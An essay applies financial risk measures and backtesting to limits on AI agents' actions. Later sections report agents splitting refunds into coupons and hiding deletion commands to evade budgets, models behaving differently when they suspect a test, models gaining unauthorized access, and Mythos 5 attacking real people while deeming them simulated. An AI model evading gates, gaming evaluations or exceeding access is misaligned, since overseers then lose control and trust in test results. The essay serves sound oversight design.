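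A separate limit on each action is stricter but has a similar gap. With a $500 limit at the 99% level, the gate lets through an action with a five-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion. If all 10,000 daily actions were like this, the company would have about a 1.8% chance each year of losing $1 billion. If it could not survive that loss, it would need a cap that makes the loss impossible.

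## Adding up many actions by many agents

A single bulk deletion has a 99% value at risk of $0, because its chance of losing $1,000,000 is 0.5%. Two independent deletions have a 0.9975% chance of at least one loss, which is still under 1%, so their combined value at risk is also $0. With a third deletion, the chance rises to about 1.5% and the value at risk becomes $1,000,000. A gate that checks each action separately calculates $0 for each deletion and allows all three. A hundred deletions, two days' work for the customer-service agent, have a 39% chance of at least one loss and a value at risk of $3,000,000.

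This is a failure of subadditivity, an axiom that expected shortfall satisfies but value at risk does not. Each deletion has a 99% expected shortfall of $500,000, so the three add up to $1,500,000, which is more than the true combined figure of about $1,007,000. Adding up expected shortfalls therefore gives a company a safe upper limit on the total, but adding up values at risk may not.

Adding up values at risk can also greatly overstate the risk. The agent's 9,950 daily refunds have a value at risk of $100 each, or $995,000 in all. If the errors are independent, the total loss from a day's refunds exceeds about $23,000 on only 1% of days. The sum for the day would therefore include $995,000 for the refunds and $0 for the 50 deletions, although the deletions account for 93% of the expected loss.

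So far the losses have been independent. Suppose instead that one fault, such as a corrupted list of closed accounts, ruins either all hundred deletions or none of them.

| A hundred deletions | Chance of any loss | Average total loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | $500,000 | $3,000,000 | about $3,200,000 |
| One shared fault | 0.5% | $500,000 | $0 | $50,000,000 |

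The shared fault can cost $100 million at once, yet the value at risk of the whole batch is $0. Subadditivity holds here, since the values at risk of the hundred deletions also add up to $0. The measure misses the loss because of tail blindness, and applying it to the whole batch instead of to each deletion does not fix that.

### How often subadditivity fails

Defenders of value at risk reply that such failures are rare in practice. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) argued in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that value at risk is subadditive for most practical applications, so banks need not choose a more complicated measure just for coherence. A later version of the paper, *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012), proves that subadditivity holds far enough out in the tail if losses follow power laws with a tail index above 1, even when the losses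 depend on each other.

The independent case is easy to derive. Take two losses with the same power law, P(L > x) = (m/x)^a. When their total is very large, one of the two is nearly always responsible for it, so the chance that the total exceeds x is about 2 × (m/x)^a. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for x gives

VaR of the pair ≈ 2^(1/a) × VaR of one loss

The two separate VaRs add up to 2 × the VaR of one loss. The VaR of the pair is therefore smaller than this sum if a is above 1 and larger if a is below 1.

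| Tail index | VaR of a pair ÷ VaR of one | Chance of a very large loss from ten actions of a tenth the size ÷ chance from one full-size action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 2 |

The last column shows what happens when a company splits one large task among ten independent agents in the hope of reducing its risk. This makes a very large loss a hundred times less likely if the tail index is 3, but twice as likely if the index is 0.7.

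Daníelsson and colleagues also checked 49,141 pairs of shares from the S&P 500 index, using 5,000 days of returns for each pair. They found no failures at the 99% level. At 99.9%, they found 410 when they read the quantile directly from the data, but at most 89 when they first fitted a power law to the tail. Many apparent failures come from estimating an extreme quantile from only a few observations. In one simulation with a tail index of 2 and 1,000 observations, fitting the tail cut the number of failures from 926 to 4 in 100,000 trials.

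This defence is good for shares, whose tail index in these data was about 3, but weaker for an agent's actions. Banks' operational losses have estimated indices of 0.7 to 1.2, and the deletion does not follow a power law. Daníelsson and colleagues give an example much like the deletion, in which two independent assets have ordinary daily movements and a 0.9% chance each of a sudden loss of 10. Each asset alone has a 99% value at risk of 3.1, but the two combined have a value at risk of 9.8. They consider this especially relevant to credit risk, where the sudden loss is a default, and a bulk deletion is more like a loan that may default than like a share.

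Raising the percentile to 99.9% helps with the deletions. Each then has a value at risk of $1,000,000, and so do three together, which is well below the $3,000,000 sum. But the same problem then arises for changes to database access that each have a 0.05% chance of losing $1,000,000. Each change has a value at risk of $0, while three together have a value at risk of $1,000,000.

### When pooling makes things worse

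Diversification can increase risk when the tail index is below 1. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, showed that spreading risks increases value at risk for extremely heavy tails but still reduces it for moderately heavy ones. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result for losses that are never negative. If independent losses follow the same power law with an index of 1 or less, their average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. Diversification therefore increases value at risk at every level, not only extreme ones. For example, with an index of exactly 1 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the 99% value at risk is $100,000 for one loss and about $205,000 for two together.

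Pooling gives each participant a smaller share of any one loss, but also a share of everyone else's losses. When the average loss is infinite, the increase in frequency outweighs the reduction in size. This is also true if losses occur only after rare triggering events, whether these are shared or separate. The result is therefore relevant to agents, because most of their actions cause no loss.

Pooling risks can raise value at risk even though no company can lose an infinite amount. In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden (2007) found that this can happen with any number of risks if the possible losses extend far enough. If the ceiling on losses is fixed, however, pooling becomes worthwhile again once there are enough risks to share. Capping the loss from each action therefore also makes it safer to have many agents.

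Expected shortfall gives no better guidance than value at risk in the uncapped case, because it is infinite whether there is one loss or many. Daníelsson and colleagues make this point in defence of value at risk.

### Dividing one error allowance over a run

A company can repair the sums without knowing how the losses depend on each other. Suppose action i has a probability αᵢ of losing more than the amount reserved for it. Then

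P(at least one action exceeds its reserve) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

This is the union bound. It holds for any dependence between the actions, because adding the probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one overrun but never understate it. If no action exceeds its reserve, the total loss cannot exceed the total reserve. So to limit the chance of an overrun to 1% for the whole run, the company has to choose individual probabilities that sum to 1%. If it divides the 1% equally among 10,000 actions, each action is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its reserve.

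For the hundred deletions, this rule allows an error probability of 0.01% each. At the 99.99% level every deletion has a value at risk of $1,000,000, so the total reserve is $100 million. That reserve is more than thirty times the deletions' joint value at risk if they are independent, but it equals the amount the company could lose if they share one fault.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses this bound as its baseline and shows that positive dependence between steps lowers the chance that a run contains any error. Likewise, the shared fault in the hundred deletions cuts the chance of at least one loss from 39% to 0.5%. But this lower chance is reassuring only if a hundred errors are no worse than one.

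An allowance of one in a million is hard to justify from data. Conformal calibration requires at least 999,999 past cases to support it. The agent performs that many actions in 100 days, but at 50 deletions a day it would take almost 55 years to perform that many deletions. Heavy tails also make the reserve much larger. For a power law, the loss exceeded one time in a million is about 22 times the 99th percentile if the tail index is 3, and more than 4,000 times if it is 1.1.

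The allowance can also be divided unequally. A refund can never lose more than $100, so a reserve of $100 always covers it and uses none of the allowance. If the day's other 50 actions are deletions, they can share the whole 1%, or 0.02% each, which requires only 4,999 past cases. Capping the loss from common actions leaves more of the allowance for the dangerous ones.

Agents that start other agents pose a further difficulty because nobody knows in advance how many actions there will be. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) lets such a tree of agents explore freely in a sandbox but assigns each approved real action a probability allowance before it runs. The allowances can never add up to more than the limit for the whole tree. One way to ensure this is to give each action half of what remains. With a limit of 1%, the first action gets 0.5%, the second 0.25% and the third 0.125%. The total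 stays below 1% however large the tree grows, but the tenth action gets only about one in 100,000.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) similarly tracks a budget of estimated tail risk across a workflow of many steps. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, the system rejects it, returns to the previous state and has the agent propose something else. If a step would use up the budget exactly, the system allows it and then stops the workflow.

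The alternative is to calibrate on complete runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (Yu et al., 2026) proves that this gives a guarantee for the next run even if each action depends on the ones before it, provided that the runs are exchangeable. Calibrating this way avoids dividing the allowance, and the minimum for a 1% guarantee is only 99 logged runs. Because the guarantee covers whole runs, it cannot identify which step was dangerous. A run may be risky because of one severe step or several moderate ones. For instance, ten independent steps with a 5% chance of harm each have about a 40% chance of causing at least one harm.

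### Quote, bind and commit

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen builds the union bound into a system that handles an agent's tool calls in three phases:

1. **Quote.** The system translates the proposed call into a standard form and estimates how much more it could lose than a harmless substitute. It adds a margin for error, and the result is the reserve. Nothing has happened outside the system yet.
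2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits into the remaining budget, the system sets it aside and issues a token for this action alone. It does both in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot spend the same part of the budget.
3. **Commit.** The tool accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the relevant data are still the same as at the quote. Otherwise the system must quote again or run the substitute.

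The agent never holds the password to the database or the payment service, so it cannot skip these phases unless an attacker has compromised something else.

The budget falls by the reserve, even if the action loses nothing. Chen assumes that, given everything so far in the run, each action's loss stays within its reserve with probability at least 1 − αᵢ. By the union bound, the total loss then stays within the total reserve throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the sum of the αᵢ. Chen's assumption is strong because it conditions on the run so far. If an earlier event has made the next deletion more dangerous, the reserve must already reflect it.

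Chen tested the system in four settings: a database, a simulated refund desk, and recorded runs of agents for a shop and an airline. For the database, three models produced 360 sequences of proposals, which Chen replayed under different budgets. Up to a budget of 6,250 units, no sequence led to a destructive action, and the average loss was at most $227. At 6,500 units, 53% of the sequences led to one because the budget was now large enough to permit it, and the average loss rose to $947.

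At the refund desk, a budget did better than a fixed cap on each action. With the cap, agents could exercise 75% of their authority (weighted by the type and size of action), and the average loss was $287. With a budget of 700 units, they could exercise 77%, and the average loss was $147. This comparison rests on only five invented scenarios. The budget needed to let agents exercise half of their authority varied by a factor of 22, from 289 units at the refund desk to 6,457 for the database, so a company cannot copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

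In a live test, three models worked on two database tasks. A budget of 500 units prevented all losses in all 30 runs. That budget was too small to cover any of the harmful actions, so the result confirms that the system enforces its budget but is no evidence that the prices are right. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. After a refusal, the models proposed an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 more priced actions. Chen defers testing the central assumption, which is that losses on new data stay within their reserves as often as they should.

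Chen also found that an agent could avoid the budget by splitting a payment. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675 units, more than the budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons for the same customer required none, because each was small enough to count as harmless. Chen therefore adds up the payments to one customer over a period and charges 1.5 × (total − $50). This alone would still let seven coupons through before the budget ran out, so the system must price the whole bundle before it allows any part of it. The companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that splitting cannot lower the charge when payments are grouped this way. Agents could also lower the reserve for deleting a table from 1,000 units to 230 by hiding the command inside a general-purpose database tool, until Chen had the system examine the command itself.

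### One account for fifty purchasing agents

Chen's experiments gave each run or scenario its own budget. A company running several agents at once can stay within each budget and still lose too much in total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an irreversibility budget that all the agents share. Before an action runs, the system charges it the 95th percentile of the loss that would remain after refunds and recovery. The action runs only if this charge fits within the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the company.

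In one simulation, fifty agents buy supplies for one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, subject to a limit on how often it orders, and the company tolerates a lasting loss of $250,000 a day. For a twentieth of the day, an alert about rising prices makes every agent a hundred times as likely to buy. Together, the agents would propose about 24 orders in calm periods and 125 during the alert. A typical order is for $15,000 and loses $3,750 on average, so the combined losses exceed the company's tolerance even though each order is within its limits.

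With limits on single orders only, the fleet's loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but the loss was 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand. With the shared account, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, and the loss stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance for every size of fleet. It stayed near that level because a typical order has a charge of $7,800, so about 32 orders fill the account, and together they lose about $120,000 on average.

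A circuit breaker, which stops all agents once the observed loss reaches the tolerance, did worse. The final loss was 3% over the tolerance when loss data arrived instantly, and 2.2 times the tolerance when the data arrived 50 time steps late, because the agents had already placed the orders by then.

The account blocks some routine work. It let through all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it, and afterwards the agents could buy very little until the next period. Doubling the account's size relieved this but led to overruns in up to 33% of runs. Letting a reviewer approve a limited number of extra orders worked better. It restored 93% of normal activity after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure that someone had knowingly accepted. Separate accounts for each workflow also helped. When one workflow went wrong and used up the shared account, a neighbouring one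 completed only 48% of its work, compared with 89% when the faulty workflow had its own limit.

When agents under an attacker's control split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the limits on single orders let all of it through. The shared account let through only $459,000, however small the orders were, and a further cap on each agent's share reduced this to $200,000. The attacker did better by spreading the attack over time, getting 72% of the money through over three periods if the account refilled at the start of each one.

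### Wrong prices and shared triggers

All these results depend on correct charges. When Mohammadi halved them, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs without warning. When the charges were four times too high, only 5% of proposed purchases went through. A company would notice that immediately, so setting the charges too high is the safer error. When agents under an attacker's control could pass off final payments as refundable, $1.0 million got through and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

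The most serious failure did not require an attacker. Mohammadi let the alert reduce the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%. A $15,000 order then lost $11,250 on average, well above its charge of $7,800, and 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance while the account still showed room for more charges. Raising the charges as soon as the alert began solved the problem. But when the system took five time steps to detect an alert that lasted fifty, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a ten-step delay was about as bad as never detecting the alert.

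Mohammadi points out that value at risk is not subadditive and that the account would also work with other measures. Expected shortfall would not have prevented this failure, because the 95% expected shortfall of the same order, calculated from the normal recovery rates, is about $8,900, still less than the average loss during the alert. The charge has to allow for the alert whichever measure the company uses.

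The simulation also assumes thin tails. Order sizes follow a log-normal distribution, which is moderately skewed, but no order can exceed $50,000 or lose more than its value. The largest possible single loss is therefore a fifth of the tolerance. The charges are 52% of order value, so a full account allows purchases of about $481,000. Even if the company recovered none of this, it would lose less than twice its tolerance.

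Deletions, by contrast, would never fill the account, because each has a charge of $0 at the 95% level. Fifty of them a day would have a 22% chance of losing at least $1,000,000, four times the tolerance, while the account showed no exposure. The experiment is good evidence that a shared account is needed to control many moderate losses, but it did not test whether a sum of percentiles can control rare, very large ones.

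### Whether agents really act together

Mohammadi examined recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether real agents respond to the same trigger in the same way. For the first, Mohammadi compared at least three attempts at each of 165 tasks and found that an agent's choice of external action depended on the task far more than chance would explain. In the second, AgentDojo, agents working on different tasks can encounter the same planted instruction. On average, agents took the same external action in 84% of the runs that shared a planted instruction. For the least effective instruction, the share was 48%.

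This is persuasive evidence that agents' actions coincide, but weaker evidence about their losses. A shared account already handles a burst of similar orders because it counts each one. The overruns in 59% of runs occurred because recoveries fell together, and the benchmarks contain no information about recoveries.

Using models from several providers may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put language-model agents into simulated financial markets and found that they made the same mistakes at the same time. When information was misleading, prices strayed five to seven times as far as they did with random traders alone. More varied models did not remove the main cause, which the paper attributes to assumptions the models share. Real markets have features that could strengthen or weaken this effect. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and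 Lee (2026) reach a compatible theoretical result, that adding more agents cannot diversify away the common exposure created when a whole fleet shares a model.

Insurers face the same problem when one fault affects many customers. Trout and colleagues judge this risk to be low for now, or manageable by excluding some losses from cover, because most uses of AI are still narrow. They expect it to grow quickly as more companies depend on a few model providers. For a single company, Mohammadi suggests charging more for each further action that follows the same trigger, so the tenth order after a price alert is charged more than the first. Nobody has yet shown how to set those higher charges, or how to recognise a shared trigger before most of the orders have gone out.

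## Testing a limit against what happened

If charges are too low, a shared budget or a limit on single actions can fail without warning. A company can look for such errors by backtesting, which means comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed. Banks mostly do this by counting exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast value at risk. If a bank's 99% forecasts are right, exceptions happen on about 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days.

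### Counting exceptions

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for Verifying the Accuracy of Risk Measurement Models*, turned this count into a statistical test. Suppose a bank promises an exception rate of p and has x exceptions in n days. The test compares the probability of that record at the promised rate with its probability at the observed rate, x/n:

LR = −2 × log[ p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x) / ( (x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n − x) ) ]

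LR is zero if the two rates are equal, and it grows as they move apart. If the forecasts are right and the record is long, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a higher value counts against the model. For a 99% forecast over 250 days, any count from one to six exceptions passes, with five giving an LR of 1.96. Seven exceptions fail, at 5.50. Zero exceptions also fail, at 5.03, because a record with none suggests that the forecasts are too high.

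One year is too short for this test to find moderate errors reliably. If the forecasts cover only 98% of days, exceptions are twice as common as the bank promised, but the count still falls between one and six about 76% of the time.

Kupiec's test also does not account for when the exceptions happen. Four exceptions in one week, unlike four spread over the year, suggest that the model adjusts too slowly to a change in the market. Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) tests for clusters by comparing the rate of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the rate on days that follow an ordinary day. If exceptions are independent, the two rates should be about equal.

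Four exceptions in 250 days give a Kupiec figure of 0.77, regardless of when they occur. Christoffersen's figure, which has the same cutoff of 3.84, is about 0.1 if the exceptions are far apart and about 23 if they occur on four consecutive days. But Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so it would not detect a cluster on a Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

### Basel's three zones

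Bank supervisors adopted the count but not the test for clusters. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) classifies each bank by its number of exceptions over the last 250 trading days, as green for zero to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The capital multiplier is normally 3 and stays there in the green zone. It rises to 3.4 at five exceptions and to 4 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

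The multiplier rises to 3.4 because five exceptions in 250 days imply coverage of 98%, and if losses follow a normal distribution, a 98th percentile must grow by about 14% to reach the 99th. The committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, keeps the zones but calls the middle one amber. Its multipliers run from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, so the largest penalty is still a third more capital.

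If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of landing in each zone:

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model thus leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with only 98% coverage stays in it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. The committee chose three zones because no single cutoff kept both errors low. It preferred an imperfect rule to leaving everything to the supervisor's judgment.

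A limit that covers 98% of losses can be much lower than one that covers 99% if the losses have a heavy tail. The 98th percentile is about 12% below the 99th for a normal distribution centred on zero, but 47% below it for a power law with a tail index of 1.1. A bank with such power-law losses could report just over half the correct figure and still have a 44% chance of a green result. The test also assumes that banks report their forecasts and losses honestly, which they have not always done.

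### The exceptions of 2026

Walker (2026) reported in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* that Goldman Sachs had three exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, the most of any major US bank, and that its multiplier rose above three for the first time in more than a decade. Three exceptions alone would leave a bank in the green zone, but the US rule counts exceptions over the preceding 250 business days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), so Goldman's earlier exceptions presumably counted as well. Buttle (2026) reported in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that US banks' exceptions more than doubled in the third quarter, when markets were volatile, and that both banks received higher multipliers.

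A cluster like this is good evidence that the forecasts were too low for that quarter's markets. A correct model has three or more exceptions in a quarter of 62 trading days only about 2.4% of the time. *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches* records that Bank of America had seven in the first quarter of 2020. If the model were correct and the days independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million.

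The banks may still have built their models well. Suppose a bank's forecast is exactly right for a calm market with normally distributed losses. If volatility doubles and the forecast stays the same, exceptions rise from 1% of days to about 12%, or seven or eight in a quarter, even if the model described the previous year well. The same market movements probably caused many of the exceptions at different banks, so these aren't separate pieces of evidence.

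A cluster is also little guide to how much money a bank lost, because each exception counts once, whatever its size. In the second quarter of 2025, JP Morgan lost a combined $188 million on two exception days but earned an average of $139 million a day from trading, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*, so two average days would have more than covered the loss. The Federal Reserve still raised the bank's multiplier to 3.5 after a third successive cluster.

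### Can anyone test expected shortfall?

Under the current Basel rules, banks set capital by expected shortfall but still backtest value at risk. For years many people in finance doubted that anyone could backtest expected shortfall, because it lacks a property called elicitability.

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule has its lowest average penalty at the true value and nowhere else. For the average loss, the squared error is such a rule. For a quantile at level α, with forecast x and loss L, the penalty is

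α × (L − x) if L is above x, and (1 − α) × (x − L) otherwise

At the 99% level, the penalty for forecasting a dollar too low is therefore 99 times the penalty for forecasting a dollar too high. For the refund, which has a 2% chance of losing $100, forecasts of $0 and $200 both have an average penalty of $1.98. A forecast of $100, the true value at risk, has the lowest average penalty, $0.98.

Expected shortfall has no such rule, as Gneiting (2011) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Two invented actions illustrate why. One always loses $500, and the other has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a 99% expected shortfall of $500. If a coin flip decides which action to take, the worst 1% of cases is made up of 0.25% that lose $1,000 and 0.75% that lose $500, so the expected shortfall is $625.

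If a scoring rule worked for expected shortfall, its average penalty would be lowest at $500 for each action. The average penalty for the coin flip is halfway between the average penalties for the two actions, so it would also be lowest at $500. But the coin flip's expected shortfall is $625, so no such rule can exist.

Fissler and Ziegel (2016) got around this in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* by proving that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. In the example, the two actions have the same expected shortfall but different values at risk, $500 and $0, so no single pair of forecasts is right for both and the contradiction disappears.

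One of the scores they allow follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for expected shortfall. If v is the forecast value at risk and e, a positive number, is the forecast expected shortfall, the penalty is

[v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − α)] / e + log e

The average of the part in square brackets is lowest when v is the true value at risk, and it then equals the true expected shortfall, ES. With that v, the average penalty is ES/e + log e, which is lowest when e equals ES.

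For the bulk deletion, which has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000,000, the true percentile loss is $0 and the true expected shortfall is $500,000. Forecasting both correctly gives an average penalty of 14.12. Forecasting an expected shortfall of $100,000 instead would raise the average to 16.51, and forecasting $1,000,000 would raise it to 14.32. However, the scores can't show which forecast is right unless the record includes disasters. There is a 37% chance that 200 deletions in a row go well, and after such a run the lowest forecast of expected shortfall has the best score.

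Acerbi and Szekely (2014) gave a different reply in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*. They argued that elicitability matters for choosing the better of two models, but that testing whether one model is right does not require it. One of their tests adds up the losses that exceeded the value at risk. Written for losses, with the same forecast for all n cases, it is

Z = (sum of the losses above VaR) / (n × (1 − α) × forecast ES) − 1

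Z is zero on average if the forecasts are right, and positive if losses are larger or more frequent than the forecasts imply. Among 1,000 deletions, five disasters of $1,000,000 each give a Z of 0. If the five cost $2,000,000 each, Z is 1. If the forecast were correct, Z would be that high only about 3% of the time. There are five exceptions in both cases, so this test detects an error in severity that counting exceptions would miss.

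The formula generally requires a distribution without a jump at the value at risk, but it also works for the deletion because its value at risk is $0. To judge whether Z is too high, a tester must also simulate losses from the model's distribution, so the bank has to keep the whole forecast rather than one number. These practical burdens do not justify rejecting expected shortfall as untestable.

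### Ordinary losses and one-in-a-million harms

A company with busy agents has far more data than a bank, which gets one observation a day. If the customer-service agent performs 10,000 actions a day and each has a 1% chance of exceeding its forecast, the company should see 100 exceptions, give or take 20. With a 2% chance, it should see about 200. A cutoff at 150 would distinguish the two rates after a single day, with an error rate far below 1% in either direction. A bank could not distinguish them nearly as reliably with a full year of 250 observations.

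This works only if the actions are independent. If a shared fault makes the actions in each batch of 100 succeed or fail together, 10,000 actions contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. Christoffersen's test would help only if the actions in a batch ran one after another.

Kupiec's test can also reject a correct model when the loss distribution has jumps. A refund never loses more than its value at risk of $100, so it never produces an exception. A deletion loses more than its value at risk of $0 in 0.5% of cases. In a day of 9,950 refunds and 50 deletions, a correct model therefore averages 0.25 exceptions. Kupiec's test at the 1% rate would firmly reject it, because that rate implies 100. The company should instead compare the exception rate for each type of action with the rate that its own loss distribution implies. For deletions, that means about 25 exceptions in 5,000,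 which takes 100 days to check.

Rare harms need far more actions. If a harm has probability p on each independent action, the chance of seeing none in n actions is (1 − p)^n. A company that wants 95% confidence that the harm is rarer than p needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, it takes about three million harm-free actions to show with 95% confidence that a harm is rarer than one in a million. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 300 days. If one harm occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million actions. If the test covers only deletions, and the agent makes 50 a day, reaching three million would take 164 years.

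A harm that occurs once in a million actions may still be too frequent. The agent performs 3.65 million actions a year, so such a harm would happen between three and four times a year on average. If each occurrence cost $1 million, a year of records showing no such harm would still be compatible with expected losses of about $3 million a year.

Conformal calibration needs only 999,999 past cases to support a rate of one in a million. But its guarantee is an average over all the calibration records a company might have collected, while the rule of three gives 95% confidence about the agent from the one record the company has. A company that says its agent is "proven" safe at one in a million is probably claiming the second kind of guarantee.

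The count starts again whenever the agent changes, and few companies will run the same agent for 300 days. Extrapolating from smaller failures can shorten the wait, but it requires assuming a shape for the tail of the loss distribution.

Calling an action harm-free also means only that nobody found any harm in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard harm can be to find. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity.

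If a search finds only three-quarters of harms, the rule of three requires four million actions without a detected harm instead of three million. The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The lower rate is reassuring only if the extra transcripts had the same potential for harm, and most of them probably did not.

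### Actions that never ran

When a gate blocks a deletion, nobody learns whether the deletion would have destroyed live accounts, so part of the evidence needed to test the gate is missing. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes they can observe.

Suppose the gate blocks 200 of 10,000 actions, and five of the 9,800 it allows cause harm. The company cannot tell how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm and how many were harmless work that the gate delayed. Without the gate, there could have been anywhere from five to 205 harmful actions. If the company treats the blocked actions as harmless when it recalibrates, it will overestimate the agent's safety and loosen the limit.

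Banks have a simpler version of this problem. They trade during the day, so their actual profit or loss differs from what yesterday's portfolio would have earned. The Basel Committee therefore requires a second comparison, with the hypothetical profit or loss if the bank had not traded. A bank can calculate this from market prices, which are available whether or not it trades, but the operator of an AI agent has no such prices for calculating the result of a deletion that never happened.

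When a bank cannot compute a day's profit or loss, that day counts as an exception, which gives banks a strong reason to keep good records. The same rule would be absurd for a gate. With a $50 limit, all 9,950 daily refunds go to review, and assuming that every rejected refund was harmful would hide the reviewers' mistakes.

When each harmful action would lose little money, the company can collect the missing evidence by letting some blocked actions run. It could release a random 5% of blocked refunds and count each harmful one as twenty. That would be about 500 refunds a day, with an expected daily loss of about $1,000. Doing the same for deletions would release only two or three a day, but the expected daily loss would be $12,500, and the company would see one disaster about every 80 days. By the time it had seen 25 disasters, enough for a rough estimate of the rate, it would have lost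 $25 million.

Testing a limit on actions that could cause large losses requires a substitute for the real outcome. A dry run can show which accounts a deletion would have removed, and a reviewer can judge whether they were in use. This works well when the harm is visible in the data, but less well for an email or a change to access rights, where the harm depends on what other people do next. In those cases the reviewer's opinion replaces the outcome, and errors in that opinion carry over into the next calibration.

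### Agents that suspect a test

A company can see the outcome of every action by running the agent without a gate in a simulated environment, where a wrong deletion does no real damage. Several of the calibration methods described earlier use such data. They assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published in December, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

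A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a more worrying figure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

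One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The results come from one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

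If a company calibrated a gate on runs like those with the added line and then deployed the agent in conditions like those without it, cheating would be almost five times as common as in the calibration data. Because the cheating rates differ by 27 percentage points, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.27. By the bound Rahman and colleagues proved, a 1% guarantee could then weaken to 28%. More test runs would not help, since they would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely.

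Tests can make agents look less safe than they are in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, OpenAI) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one. An agent that misunderstands the purpose of a test may therefore fail it and still behave well in production, so a company cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin.

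An agent that believes it is in a test can also cause harm outside one. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. A company should therefore count harmful actions in a simulation as evidence, even when the agent reasons that nothing is at stake.

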